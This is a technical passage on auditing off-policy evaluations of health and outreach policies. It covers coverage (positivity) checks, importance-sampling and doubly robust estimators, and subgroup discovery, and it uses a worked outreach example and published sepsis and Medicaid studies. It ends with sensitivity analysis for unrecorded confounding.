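OverRule learns its second rule from a propensity model's labels, so it inherits that model's mistakes. *Relaxed covariate overlap and margin-based causal effect estimation* (2018) raises the same objection to decision trees fitted to such labels. If the logistic regression above labels the rural members as covered, no rule learned from its labels will identify them as poorly covered.

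A tree can instead predict the past action. It splits the cases on one feature at a time, choosing splits that separate visited members from called ones. An auditor then looks for end groups in which nearly everyone got the same action. *A discriminative approach for finding and characterizing positivity violations using decision trees* (Karavani, Bak and Shimoni, 2019) gives an artificial example with two features. Everyone with positive values of both got the same treatment, but the treatment groups looked alike on each feature separately. The tree found this gap, which a check of one feature at a time would miss.

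Trees also reveal gaps that are due to chance, because with enough splits every person ends up in a group of one. To check for this, Karavani and colleagues grow many trees on random resamples of the data and calculate the share that place each case in a one-sided group. If the share is low, the gap is probably due to chance. A high share is weaker evidence that the gap is real, because every resample comes from the same log and repeats its chance patterns.

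Karavani and colleagues also calculate how likely a group's mix of actions would be by chance, comparing each group with the whole dataset. About 40% of all members got a visit, so by that comparison the 120 rural members of group B are very unlikely to have all gone without one by chance. But that result mostly reflects the shortage of visits in group B generally and has little to do with the rural districts. If care workers had picked ten members of group B at random, they would have missed all 120 rural members about 6% of the time, so the rural gap could be an accident.

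Only someone who knows the programme can tell whether the gap will recur. If the travel budget didn't cover visits outside the city, next year's log will have the same gap, but next year's visits may fill it if it was an accident.

The PoRT algorithm (Positivity Regression Trees) searches more systematically. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) explains that PoRT first grows one tree for each feature, then one for each pair of features, and so on up to a chosen limit. It flags any large enough group in which the share getting an action is below a cut-off. One option for the cut-off is 5/(√n × ln n), which falls as the number of cases n rises. For the outreach log, it is 1.3%. Group B as a whole passes with 2%, but the search over pairs flags its rural members.

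PoRT would miss the rural members under other common settings. With a minimum group size of 5% of the log, it would skip them because they make up only 4.8%. With a cut-off of 5%, it would flag group B in the first round. PoRT drops a feature after flagging a group defined by that feature, so it would never combine group with district.

The search can also flag many groups. Chatton and colleagues applied it to a survey of 6,224 students to find groups in which hardly anyone was highly religious. It flagged 14 groups, 13 of them among the 1,175 students who had experienced violence in childhood. One group, defined by parents' education, had 57 students, of whom 2.0% were highly religious, just below the 2.1% cut-off. The researchers attributed such gaps to chance, because parents' education doesn't prevent anyone from being religious.

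### Distance to the nearest logged cases

Another simple tool measures how far a proposed action is from the most similar actions in the log. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the average distance to the *k* nearest logged actions, and warns that real systems also need to consider the state. In the outreach log, "visit" occurs 1,010 times, so a proposed visit always looks well covered if only actions are compared. The auditor also has to measure how far a rural member of group B is from the nearest member who got a visit.

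Whether a rural member of group B appears far from others in the data depends on how the auditor scales the features. A town member of group B differs from her in district, and a rural member of group A differs in group. If the distance also includes 40 health measurements, a single difference in district or group may barely change it, and she will seem to have close neighbours. Distance is more useful for finding people who are unusual in many ways at once.

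Steier describes a related check based on leverage scores, which are higher when the logged cases give less information about a combination of features under a linear model. Like the logistic regression, this check can miss a combination that is absent from the log. If the model has separate terms for group and district, and uses only the visited members, the score is 0.100 for a town member of group B and 0.106 for a rural one. The scores are almost equal, although the log has ten visits to group B's town members and none to its rural members. This happens because the model assumes that living in a rural district changes the result of a visit equally in both groups, so it fills the gap with data from group A's rural members.

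### Gaps that open over time, and amounts

In a sequence of decisions, a region can be well covered at first and poorly covered later. *Is checking for sequential positivity violations getting you down?* (Chatton, Schomaker and colleagues, 2025) extends PoRT to this case. They studied 2,352 children with HIV in South Africa, Malawi and Zimbabwe, and checked policies that start treatment once a child's count of CD4 immune cells falls below a threshold. For the policy with the higher threshold, they found no gaps in coverage in the first three months, two at six months and 13 at nine months.

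One of these gaps contained 43 children who were fairly healthy at the start and then declined quickly. The policy would have started treatment at six months, but doctors started it for only one of them (2.3%). When the researchers pooled all the time points, the gaps disappeared. Pooling relies on the assumption that doctors choose treatment the same way at six months as at one month for children with similar measurements. An auditor who pools should state this assumption, because the good coverage depends on it.

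Actions that are amounts, such as the length of a visit, need a different calculation, since almost no two amounts are equal. *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026) first predicts the amount from a person's features, then estimates how widely actual amounts vary around the prediction. From these it computes the probability that the amount falls in a given interval, such as 45 to 60 minutes. A low probability means the records contain little information about visits of that length for that person.

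### When there are many features

All these searches are for poorly covered regions in a log that mostly has good coverage. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) argues that poor coverage becomes normal when there are many features. Analysts record more features to reduce the chance of missing a confounder. But the added features also make staff's decisions easier to predict, which pushes many propensities closer to 0 or 1.

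Small differences across many features are enough to leave some regions poorly covered. Suppose half of all patients got a treatment, and each of many independent yes-or-no features is present in 55% of the treated patients and 45% of the others.

| Number of features | Best possible accuracy in predicting the treatment | Patients with a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 100% |
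| 100 | 84% | 52% |
| 400 | 98% | 7% |

No single feature reveals a problem here, and no short rule describes the uncovered patients. Removing these patients would leave a small, odd group.

D'Amour and colleagues prove a general limit. If every propensity is between η and 1 − η, half the patients got the treatment, and the *p* features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, then the average difference between treated and untreated patients on a feature is at most

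√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p.

With η at 0.1, the limit is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.13 for 400. The features in the table differ by 0.2, so 400 of them cannot meet the condition. The limit applies to the population, so collecting more records doesn't relax it. A second result gives auditors a quick test. If every propensity is between 0.1 and 0.9, no model can predict the treatment correctly more than 90% of the time.

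The objection is weaker when features overlap in what they measure. Many hospital measurements reflect the same underlying illness, and if a few such factors explain most of the variation, the limit need not shrink as features are added. The objection is also weaker when the candidate policy is close to past practice, because evaluating such a policy requires less coverage than comparing all treatments.

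D'Amour and colleagues discuss several other ways to deal with poor coverage, each of which requires an assumption. If staff based their decisions on only a few features, coverage for those features is enough, provided they include every confounder. Alternatively, the analyst can make an assumption about outcomes, for example that a visit helps everyone equally. Visits raised the success rate in group B from 60% to 70%, so under this assumption rural members would also gain ten points, and the range of 53.2% to 77.2% would become a single number. But the assumption also rules out the differences between groups that an audit is meant to find.

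Some newer methods use a milder version of this idea. *Estimating PATE under positivity violations* (Maßmann, 2026) builds on an approach that fits a flexible tree-based model where the treatment groups overlap and extends its trends into the regions where they don't. This keeps everyone in the analysis, but the estimates for uncovered people depend on those trends continuing. *MOSIC* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead requires adequate propensities for every member of a group as it searches for groups that benefit from a treatment.

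The last option is to drop features that predict the action but do not affect the outcome. If care workers skipped the rural districts only because of the drive, and living there made no difference to members' health or to how well visits work, the analyst could leave district out and use the ten visits in town as evidence about rural members too. But people in rural districts may also live far from a hospital, which could affect both how ill they become and whether they are admitted. In that case, the analyst has to keep district in the analysis, and the coverage gap remains.

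## Estimating the policy's value for each group

Coverage figures show how much evidence a log contains about a policy, but outreach planners also need to know whether the policy would do better than past practice. Under past practice, 60.2% of group B stayed out of hospital. To judge a policy of visiting everyone, an analyst has to estimate what that rate would be if every member of group B got a visit. The four most common estimators give similar answers where coverage is good, but can differ where it is thin because each handles the missing evidence differently.

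### Reweighting the recorded outcomes

Importance sampling multiplies each person's recorded outcome by their importance weight, then averages over everyone in the group. In group B, the seven successful visits each have a weight of 50, so the estimate is 7 × 50 / 500, or 70%. This method is right on average if the propensities are right and the log covers the policy, but a single estimate can exceed 100%. Suppose the plan had chosen members for visits by lottery, with a known 2% chance each. If the lottery had happened to pick 15 members instead of ten, and 11 of those visits had succeeded, the estimate would be 11 × 50 / 500, or 110%.

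Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people:

V = Σ wG / Σ w,

where w is a person's weight and G is their total reward. In the lottery example, this gives 11/15, or 73%. The result always lies between the worst and best recorded outcomes. In exchange, the method is slightly biased in small samples.

The two methods also differ in how they treat people without matching cases. Suppose again that care workers never visited the 120 rural members of group B, so the ten visited members in town have a weight of 38 each. Importance sampling gives 7 × 38 / 500, or 53.2%, as if visits would fail every rural member, but only because a success counts as 1 and a hospital stay as 0. If the plan scored a hospital stay as −1 and anything else as 0, the same method would give −0.228, which means a success rate of 77.2%, as if visits would work for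 every rural member. These two figures are the ends of the range of success rates consistent with the log, and an arbitrary choice of scale determines which one the analyst gets. The self-normalised method gives 70% on either scale because it in effect assumes that rural members would respond as town members did.

With long sequences, the self-normalised method can give a high score to almost any policy if most patients survive. About 94% of patients survived in Sun and Tang's sepsis data, where survival scores 100 and death 0. If two patients carry all the weight, there is an 89% chance that both survived, which gives the policy a score of 100. One of their policies scored 96.88, compared with 94.09 for the clinicians, with an effective sample size of 2.19. Sun and Tang computed its 95% interval, from 91.6 to 99.9, by resampling the same patients, so the interval cannot show how other patients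 would have fared under the policy.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

An analyst can instead use the direct method, which fits a model to predict the outcome from a person's features and the action, then averages its predictions for the actions the policy would take. Suppose this model is a linear regression fitted to the outreach log, with one term for the group and one for a visit, so that a visit has the same effect in both groups. When the regression estimates that effect, it weights each group by the number of members × propensity × (1 − propensity). This is 500 for group A and 9.8 for group B, so group B gets only 1.9% of the weight.

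Suppose only five of the ten visits in group B had succeeded, so that visited members did ten percentage points worse than those who got a call. The regression would still estimate that visits add 9.6 points. It would predict a 69% success rate for visits in group B, with a 95% interval from 64% to 75%. The Wilson interval for the ten visits alone runs from 24% to 76%. Even if all ten visits had failed, the regression would predict 67%.

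The narrow interval is correct only if visits work equally well in both groups, which an audit should check. Giving group B its own visit effect would bring the estimate back to 50%, with a wide interval. A logistic regression with the same visit effect for both groups would predict 71%, because it holds the odds ratio constant instead of the difference in success rates.

Fitted Q evaluation extends the direct method to sequences of decisions. It starts with a value of zero for every state and action. Each round refits the model to the reward for a step plus the discounted value of the next state, assuming the candidate policy chooses the next action, whereas Q-learning assumes the action with the highest estimated value. After 20 rounds, the estimates include rewards from 20 steps. If the log has few examples of an action in some state, the poorly supported estimate for that action also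 affects the estimates for earlier states.

*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* used this method to compare a learned policy with clinicians at three levels of severity. In one database, the estimated gains were 0.093, 0.099 and 0.092, on a scale where the clinicians' policy scored 1.84. The gains could be nearly equal because the policy helps all three groups about equally, or because the model mostly shares one effect across groups.

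Doubly robust estimation combines a model with importance weights. For a single decision, it averages

Q(x, π) + w × (Y − Q(x, a))

over everyone in the group. Q(x, π) is the model's prediction under the candidate policy, Y is the recorded outcome, and Q(x, a) is the prediction for the action the person actually got. The second term corrects the model wherever the logged action matches the policy's. The result is right on average if either the outcome model or the propensities are right.

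The table shows what each method would estimate for visiting all of group B if five of the ten visits had succeeded.

| Method | Visits spread across the group | All ten visits in town |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 50% | 38% |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Regression with a common visit effect | 69% | 69% |
| Doubly robust, using that regression | 50% | 55% |

When all ten visits are in town, the doubly robust method corrects the prediction for town members from 69% to 50%. There are no rural visits, so the prediction for rural members stays at 69%. The correction also depends on only ten people, so the estimate is about as uncertain as one from importance sampling.

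In the actual log, seven visits succeeded, and the last three methods all estimate 70% even when every visit was in town. They agree only because visited members happened to do ten points better than called members in both groups, so agreement between estimators is not a sign of good coverage.

### Finding groups with a clear benefit or harm

A policy that is better on average can still harm some patients. Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, look for groups of patients in which an analyst can estimate the effect of a new policy confidently. Their algorithm, GIOPE, splits patients on one feature at a time, like a decision tree, and keeps a split only if it lowers a loss. The loss is the average over patients of

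−T² + 2V + C × max(0, α − (|T| − c√V)).

T is the estimated effect in the patient's group, the value of the candidate policy minus that of past practice, and V is a cautious estimate of the variance of T. The first term rewards splits that separate patients who gain from patients who lose. The second penalises uncertain estimates. The third adds a penalty unless the effect, less a margin for uncertainty, is at least α, the smallest effect clinicians would care about. The constants c and C set the size of the margin and the penalty.

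The algorithm computes V from the effective sample size:

V = g² (1/ESS − 1/n),

where g is the largest possible total reward and n is the number of patients in the group. Keramati and colleagues prove that the true variance is no larger than this. If the new policy is identical to past practice, every weight is 1, the effective sample size equals n, and V is zero.

The ordinary sample variance can be misleadingly small. Among the 120 rural members who never got a visit, importance sampling estimates the value of a visit as zero. If 60% of them stayed out of hospital after a call, the estimated effect of visiting them is −60 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.5 points. A program using the sample variance would therefore report that visits severely harm these members. With GIOPE's formula, the effective sample size is zero and V is infinite, so the program would not put these members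 in a separate group. In simulations with 13 steps, using the sample variance produced 26 groups on average, while GIOPE produced four.

This caution can also hide a poorly covered group. In the outreach log, √V is about 2 percentage points for group A and 31 for group B. Splitting the members into these groups would raise the first two terms of the loss from 0.005 to 0.036. It would also raise the third term under the settings the researchers used for real patients (α = 0 and c = 2). GIOPE would therefore keep everyone together and report an average gain of six points. An auditor would need each group's coverage figures to see that this average is weak evidence about group B.

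The first test of GIOPE used 50,000 simulated sepsis patients. The new policy used ventilators more and vasopressors less than the simulated past practice. It was better on average but worse for some groups, including diabetics. GIOPE found groups of patients with diabetes and a raised heart rate for whom the effect was clearly negative. Its estimates were more accurate than those of a causal forest, a standard method for single decisions, though both became less accurate as the number of steps grew. The test was easier than a hospital audit because the researchers knew the exact propensities.

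They then used the records of 14,971 real sepsis patients, 18.4% of whom died, to design a policy close to what clinicians did. Self-normalised importance sampling valued it at 65.33, 2.43 more than the clinicians' policy, with an effective sample size of 146.8. The death rate implies that rewards ran from −100 to +100, so the gain equals about 1.2 percentage points of survival. The margin of error for the policy's value is roughly 12.5 on the reward scale, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

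GIOPE divided these patients into five groups. In a figure caption, the researchers write that the policy will "likely" harm two of them, but in the main text they write that these patients may see no benefit or even harm. The main text fits the evidence better because, as the researchers point out, noise in the weights affects the results twice, first when the algorithm forms the groups and again when it estimates their effects. They also required at least 1,000 patients in each group, so the algorithm could not have identified harm to a smaller group.

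For a second policy, which gave vasopressors more often, GIOPE found negative effects in three groups of sicker patients. This matched an intensive-care doctor's expectations, which gives the result some support. But if the recorded features do not fully capture severity, the same pattern could appear even if the drugs did no harm.

The preprint of *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* adds that GIOPE defines groups only by patients' condition at the start. The method would miss a group whose members look like everyone else on admission but respond differently to treatment. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) also chooses a policy for each subgroup, aiming for the largest gain over past practice. Choosing the best of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the gain, especially in small subgroups.

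### Two audits of a Medicaid programme

Basu and colleagues' study of Medicaid outreach reports results by age, race, sex and other characteristics. All seven authors are affiliated with Waymark, the company that runs the programme. Their method, FG-FARL, predicts each member's risk of an adverse event and sets a risk threshold for each group. It then treats the records below the threshold as safe and trains a policy on them.

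In this study, "coverage" means the share of states judged safe, which was between 87.7% and 88.0% in every age group in the main run. Coverage in the statistical sense also depends on the action, but the risk model uses only the member's situation, so a state can count as safe even if nobody like that member ever got a home visit. The groups' figures are nearly equal because the method sets each group's threshold so that about 90% of its states fall below it. By this definition, both groups in the outreach log could have 90% coverage, even though care workers visited only 2% of group B.

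The study's main value estimates are almost identical. FG-FARL and a method with one threshold for everyone both score −0.165941, and behaviour cloning scores −0.165938. A version of behaviour cloning that reweights the groups scores −0.166113. Basu and colleagues attribute the near-ties to simple features, rare adverse events and policies that mostly follow past behaviour, and they warn against concluding much from them.

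The published coefficients suggest that FG-FARL's policy also makes the same recommendation for nearly everyone. The largest coefficient is 0.004, so a change of one standard deviation in any listed feature shifts the odds between two actions by less than 1%. The evaluation model has separate terms for the state and the action but no interaction between them, so, like the common-effect regression, it estimates the same effect of an action for everyone. It therefore could not show that home visits help one group more than another.

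Basu and colleagues also report nine estimates from a neural network, which they treat only as a sensitivity check. The estimates range from −4.3 to +4.2. Six are positive, but the true values cannot be, because adverse events have a negative reward and everything else has a reward of zero. The reported times are 0.48 seconds for training the network and 0.00 seconds for evaluating it, so the evaluation may not have run properly.

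*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method by the same team, using 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients. Its subgroup "values" are averages of the rewards in the log, so they don't depend on the proposed policy. The FG-FARL study does estimate values for two policies, but the groups rank in the same order.

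| Group | Average recorded reward, earlier study | Estimated value, FG-FARL | Estimated value, reweighted behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.150 | −0.123 | −0.123 |
| White | −0.177 | −0.127 | −0.127 |
| Asian | −0.199 | −0.156 | −0.156 |
| Hispanic | −0.206 | −0.199 | −0.199 |
| Other | −0.218 | −0.206 | −0.206 |

Some of the differences between groups are probably not due to chance. For example, FG-FARL's 95% interval is −0.153 to −0.095 for Black members and −0.235 to −0.180 for the "other" category. But the two policies have the same estimates in every group, so the estimates seem to reflect mainly how often each group had adverse events in the past.

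The action data may also have a problem. In the earlier study, a model trained to predict which of nine actions staff chose was right 11.1% of the time, the same as random guessing. Always predicting the most common action would do better unless all nine were about equally common, which would be surprising in a programme where actions range from text messages to home visits.

Audits like these can show that one group had more adverse events or that the risk model underestimates one group's risk, but not whether the policy's recommendations would harm a group. To assess that, the auditor needs the number of matching cases for each action in each group and an estimate of how the policy's results would differ from those of past practice.

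### Testing many groups

If the policy harms nobody, an auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the auditor flags a group only if its p-value is at most 0.25%. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

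Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes harm in small groups harder to detect. Suppose visits lower the success rate in group B from 60% to 40%. With ten visits, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the harm only if two or fewer succeed, which would happen 17% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the test detects it only if one or none succeeds, which would happen 5% of the time. A result of "no significant harm" would therefore be almost no evidence that visits are harmless for group B.

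*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (Acharya and Yener, 2026) tries to avoid some of these problems by forming groups without looking at outcomes. It clusters people by their features in one part of the data, ranks the clusters by estimated benefit, and tests the resulting policy on the rest. It studies three hypothetical changes: from obesity to a lower weight, from high to lower blood glucose, and from a history of smoking to none. Each policy could select 70% of eligible people.

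Several clustering methods were compared with a tree that forms groups from estimated benefits, and no method was significantly better than another after Holm's correction. For the glucose policy, the estimated share of people without diabetes was 73.0% to 73.5% with the clustering methods and 72.2% with the tree.

The methods still selected different people, which an audit that compared only average values would miss. Acharya and Yener measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of people both policies select divided by the number at least one selects. For the glucose policy, the index was 0.86 between two of the clustering methods but 0.58 between these and a third. For smoking, the lowest reported figure was 0.51. Two random selections of 70% of the same people would have an index of about 0.54, so some pairs of methods agreed on whom to help no more than expected by chance.

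The ranking also favours large groups because it multiplies the average benefit by the number of eligible people. In the smoking analysis, clusters with many epilepsy patients had a positive estimated benefit, but two of the methods left them out because the clusters were small.

Acharya and Yener also tested two safety rules. The first admits a cluster only if a cautious lower bound on its benefit is above zero, with a Bonferroni-style correction for the number of clusters. It rejected every cluster in the glucose analysis. The second pulls each cluster's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the estimate is noisy, and admits the cluster if the probability of a benefit is at least 90%. It usually selected the same clusters as using no safety rule.

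Pulling estimates towards the average can make a poorly covered group look safe. Suppose five of group B's ten visits had succeeded, so that the observed effect was −10 percentage points. With an assumed average effect of +10 points and a standard deviation of 5 points between groups, group B's estimate would be +8 points, with a 96% probability of a benefit. Group B would pass almost entirely because of group A's results.

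### How modelling choices change the result

Choices that seem technical can change both the learned policy and its estimated value. One is how to summarise patients' conditions, including how many clusters, or patient states, to sort them into.

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how many states to cluster patients into. They studied 36,570 hospital stays of patients who needed extra oxygen, and a policy for deciding each day whether to give a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. They compared policies with between 20 and 160 states on ten random divisions of the data. The policy they chose has 60 states, and it leaves the decision to clinicians in 36, recommends their usual choice in 22, and recommends a different one in only two.

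For patients who passed through those states, the estimated death rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues checked their results with three other estimators. Staying close to past practice makes the overall estimate more reliable, but estimates for small groups remain unreliable. Of the 6,805 stays in the test data, only 26 were by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and even fewer would have passed through the two states where the policy differs from past practice.

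The length of the time step also matters. Sun and Tang trained policies with one step length and tested them on data divided into steps of a different length. The table shows the results for policies trained with eight-hour steps and a neural network that imitated clinicians. They selected a separate policy for each row.

| Time step in the test data | Estimated survival | Effective sample size |
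|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96.4% | 16 |
| 2 hours | 96.9% | 2.2 |
| 4 hours | 96.5% | 19 |
| 8 hours | 94.1% | 431 |

The clinicians' figure is also 94.1%. The policies appear to beat the clinicians by two to three points in the first three rows, where the effective sample size is tiny, but not in the last row, where it is much larger. Fitted Q evaluation gave the policy in the last row 95.3%, so whether it seems to improve on the clinicians also depends on the estimator. Some of Sun and Tang's intervals for fitted Q evaluation don't contain their own estimates, so they can't be a reliable guide to the uncertainty. For example, one estimate is 94.38, but its interval runs from 94.69 to 94.90.

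The estimated value also depends on the reward. Some sepsis studies reward only survival, while others also reward improvements in clinical risk scores, with different weights. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records with different rewards and estimators. Under some combinations, policies that chose treatments at random scored higher than learned ones. A high score under one reward and one estimator is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good, though these results don't show that random treatment is as good as a learned policy.

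A policy can look better than clinicians on one measure and worse on another in the same study. *Smart Imitator* compares seven learned sepsis policies with the clinicians' own, using a form of importance sampling and a separate estimate of mortality. Four have a lower value than the clinicians' policy under importance sampling, but all seven have lower estimated mortality. One of the four has a value of 3.47, compared with the clinicians' 9.40, but its estimated mortality is 14.8%, compared with their 21.4%. The learned policies' effective sample sizes range from 80 to 1,266, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians.

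An auditor can repeat the estimate for each group with different numbers of patient states, time-step lengths, rewards and estimators, and report the full range of results. If the estimated effect for group B changes from benefit to harm when only the number of states changes, the log does not support a conclusion for that group, even if each confidence interval is narrow.

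## Testing how far unrecorded reasons could change the result

Changing the number of patient states or the estimator cannot reveal an unrecorded reason for past decisions, because every version of the analysis uses the same log. Good coverage doesn't reveal it either. Care workers visited half of group A, so coverage there is good, but the group's records would look the same if visits had no effect.

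Suppose half of group A's members live with a relative, but the log doesn't record this. Whether or not a care worker visits, all the members who live with a relative stay out of hospital, and so do half of those who live alone. Care workers visited 60% of the members who live with a relative, perhaps because someone was there to open the door, and 40% of those who live alone.

| Group A | Got a visit | Of these, stayed out of hospital | Got a call | Of these, stayed out of hospital |
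|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a relative (1,000) | 600 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Living alone (1,000) | 400 | 200 | 600 | 300 |
| All, as the log shows them | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 700 |

The last row matches the outreach log. Visited members did ten percentage points better only because more of them had a relative at home. Members with and without a relative at home both got plenty of visits and calls, so the coverage figures would all look normal.

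If we assume no limit on how strongly unrecorded reasons influenced past decisions, the log supports only a very wide range of success rates. Of the 2,000 members, 1,000 were visited, and 800 of those stayed out of hospital. Nobody knows how the other 1,000 would have fared with a visit, so the success rate of visiting everyone could be anything from 40% to 90%. Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming such a limit. The analyst then relaxes the limit until the conclusion changes.

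### The marginal sensitivity model

The most common version is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, state it in terms of two propensities. One, e, is the probability of the action given the recorded features. The other, e₀, is the probability given those features and the unrecorded reasons as well. The model assumes that

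1/Λ ≤ [e₀/(1 − e₀)] / [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Λ.

Knowing the unrecorded reasons could therefore multiply or divide the odds of the action by at most Λ. When Λ is 1, there is no unrecorded confounding. In the example with relatives, e is 0.5, so the odds of a visit are 1. The true odds are 1.5 for members with a relative (0.6/0.4) and 1/1.5 for the others, so the model holds with Λ = 1.5. The analyst does not have to specify what the unrecorded reasons are, how many there are, or how strongly they affect the outcome.

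The limit on the odds gives a limit on the weights. For the policy that visits everyone, a visited member's correct weight is 1/e₀, which equals 1 + (1 − e₀)/e₀. The second term is one divided by the odds, so it can differ from (1 − e)/e by at most a factor of Λ. The weight w must therefore satisfy

1 + (1 − e)/(Λe) ≤ w ≤ 1 + Λ(1 − e)/e.

In group A, (1 − e)/e is 1, so with Λ = 2, a weight that would otherwise be 2 can be anything from 1.5 to 3.

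In group B, the calculation works only for the 380 members outside the rural districts. Ten of them got a visit, so (1 − e)/e is 37, and the weight of 38 becomes a range from 19.5 to 75. The 120 rural members had no chance of a visit, and doubling odds of zero still gives zero, so the model does not limit how they would respond to visits.

### Making the weights average correctly

The simplest way to get a range for the success rate is to give every successful visit the largest weight and every failed one the smallest, then do the reverse. In group A, the highest self-normalised estimate is 800 × 3 / (800 × 3 + 200 × 1.5), or 89%, and the lowest is 67%. But neither set of weights can be right, because correct weights add up to the size of the group, apart from chance variation. Group A has 2,000 members, while the weights add up to 2,700 in the first case and 1,800 in the second.

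Requiring the weights to total 2,000 narrows the range. The rate is highest when each of the 200 failures gets a weight of 1.5, or 300 in total, which leaves 1,700 for the successes, a rate of 85%. It is lowest when each failure gets a weight of 3, or 600 in total, which leaves 1,400, a rate of 70%. For group B, the weights must total 380, and each of the 3 failures gets a weight between 19.5 and 75. The highest rate is therefore (380 − 3 × 19.5)/380, or about 85%, and the lowest is (380 − 3 × 75)/380, or about 41%.

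| At Λ = 2, before sampling error | Group A | Group B outside the rural districts |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,000 | 10 |
| Successful visits | 800 | 7 |
| Range of weights | 1.5 to 3 | 19.5 to 75 |
| Success rate, any total weight | 67% to 89% | 38% to 90% |
| Success rate, correct total weight | 70% to 85% | 41% to 85% |
| Success rate under past practice | 75% | 60.3% |

These limits are easier to explain to a manager as failure rates. At Λ = 2, the called members of group A could have failed with a visit at anywhere from half to twice the 20% rate of those who were visited, or 10% to 40%. For the called members of group B, the range is 15% to 60%, compared with 30% for those who were visited. The 120 rural members of group B might all succeed or all fail with a visit, and including them widens the range for the whole group's success rate to between 31% and 88%.

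With many recorded features, the weights have to average correctly for every kind of case, which can mean infinitely many conditions. Dorn and Guo prove that a single condition, based on one quantile of the outcome, gives the same range as all of them. No narrower range is possible without more assumptions. They also show that a widely used 2019 method, which leaves these conditions out, can give a much wider range. In one of their examples, half the people got the treatment and one recorded feature predicts the outcome. If this feature has a standard deviation of 3, the older method's range is more than three times as wide as it needs to be.

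An auditor with an unnecessarily wide range may dismiss a sound result as fragile. But the new approach's narrower ranges are less reliable in small samples. In one of Dorn and Guo's simulations with 500 records, the older method's 90% confidence intervals contained the whole true range every time, while those from three versions of the new approach did so 81% to 96% of the time. Dorn and Guo's guarantees for the estimator assume a continuous outcome, such as blood pressure, although the formula for the range also holds for yes-or-no outcomes.

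### The break-even Λ

A policy's break-even Λ is the value of Λ at which its advantage could vanish. Members who got a visit under past practice would also get one under the new policy, so any gain has to come from those who got a call. In group A, 30% of called members ended up in hospital. Under the model, their failure rate with a visit could have been as high as Λ × 20%, which reaches 30% at Λ = 1.5. In group B outside the rural districts, the corresponding rates are 40% and 30%, so the advantage could vanish at a Λ of about 1.33.

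The break-even Λ describes the worst case. In the example with relatives, a reason that multiplied the odds by 1.5 cancelled the whole effect only because members with a relative never went to hospital. If 90% of them and 60% of the others had stayed out of hospital, care workers would have had to visit two-thirds of the first group and one-third of the second to produce the same log, which requires Λ = 2. A reason that affects the outcome less must affect the decision more to cancel the same effect. Dorn and Guo show, in a related result, that when outcomes follow a bell curve, the range is narrower if the recorded features predict the outcome well.

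These figures leave out chance variation. In group A, the lower end of the 95% interval for visits is 77.4%, and using it instead of 80% reduces the break-even Λ from 1.5 to about 1.33. In group B, the lower end is 39.7%, well below the 60% success rate of calls, so the advantage of visits could disappear even at Λ = 1. Only group A has enough visits for unrecorded reasons to be the main concern, even though the two groups have similar break-even values.

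*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives formulas for a policy's worst-case value under this model, and a program can use these formulas to choose policies. For group A, a program that compared the worst-case value of visits with the value of past practice would choose visits if Λ were below 1.5 and keep past practice if Λ were higher.

### Judging whether such a Λ is plausible

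The data cannot show the true Λ, but the recorded features can provide a benchmark. The analyst fits a propensity model with all the recorded features, then refits it without one of them. For each person, the ratio between the two estimated odds shows how much that feature mattered. The analyst repeats this for every feature and compares the ratios with the break-even Λ.

Suppose the log records whether members of group A went to hospital the year before. Half of them did, and care workers visited 55% of these members and 45% of the others. The odds of a visit are then 1.22 for members who went to hospital and 1/1.22 for the others. Without this feature, the odds are 1 for everyone, so including it changes each member's odds by a factor of 1.22. To cancel the advantage of visits, an unrecorded reason would have to change the odds by a factor of about 1.5, which is about as much as two such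 features combined (1.22 × 1.22).

In group B, leaving out district changes the odds for members outside the rural districts from 10/370 to 10/490, a ratio of 1.32. An unrecorded reason that affected these members' odds as much as district did would almost reach the break-even value of 1.33. For rural members, the odds change from zero to 10/490, so no finite Λ would be large enough. Leaving out group membership changes the odds for group B as a whole by a factor of 33. Some features therefore influenced care workers far more than a Λ of 1.33 allows.

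This yardstick has weaknesses. If two recorded features carry nearly the same information, leaving out either one changes little, even if the two together matter a great deal. Estimates from ten visits are also noisy, so some large ratios may be due to chance. Most importantly, an unrecorded reason may be stronger than any recorded one. For example, a doctor's impression at the bedside may combine many signs that nobody wrote down.

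*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* uses this approach, following earlier work by Hsu and Small. It also calibrates Λ with an instrument, something that affected the decision and could affect the outcome only through that decision, such as which care worker was on duty. The paper still calls the choice of Λ unresolved and says choosing it may require knowledge of the field. For the outreach plan, this could mean asking care workers how they chose whom to visit.

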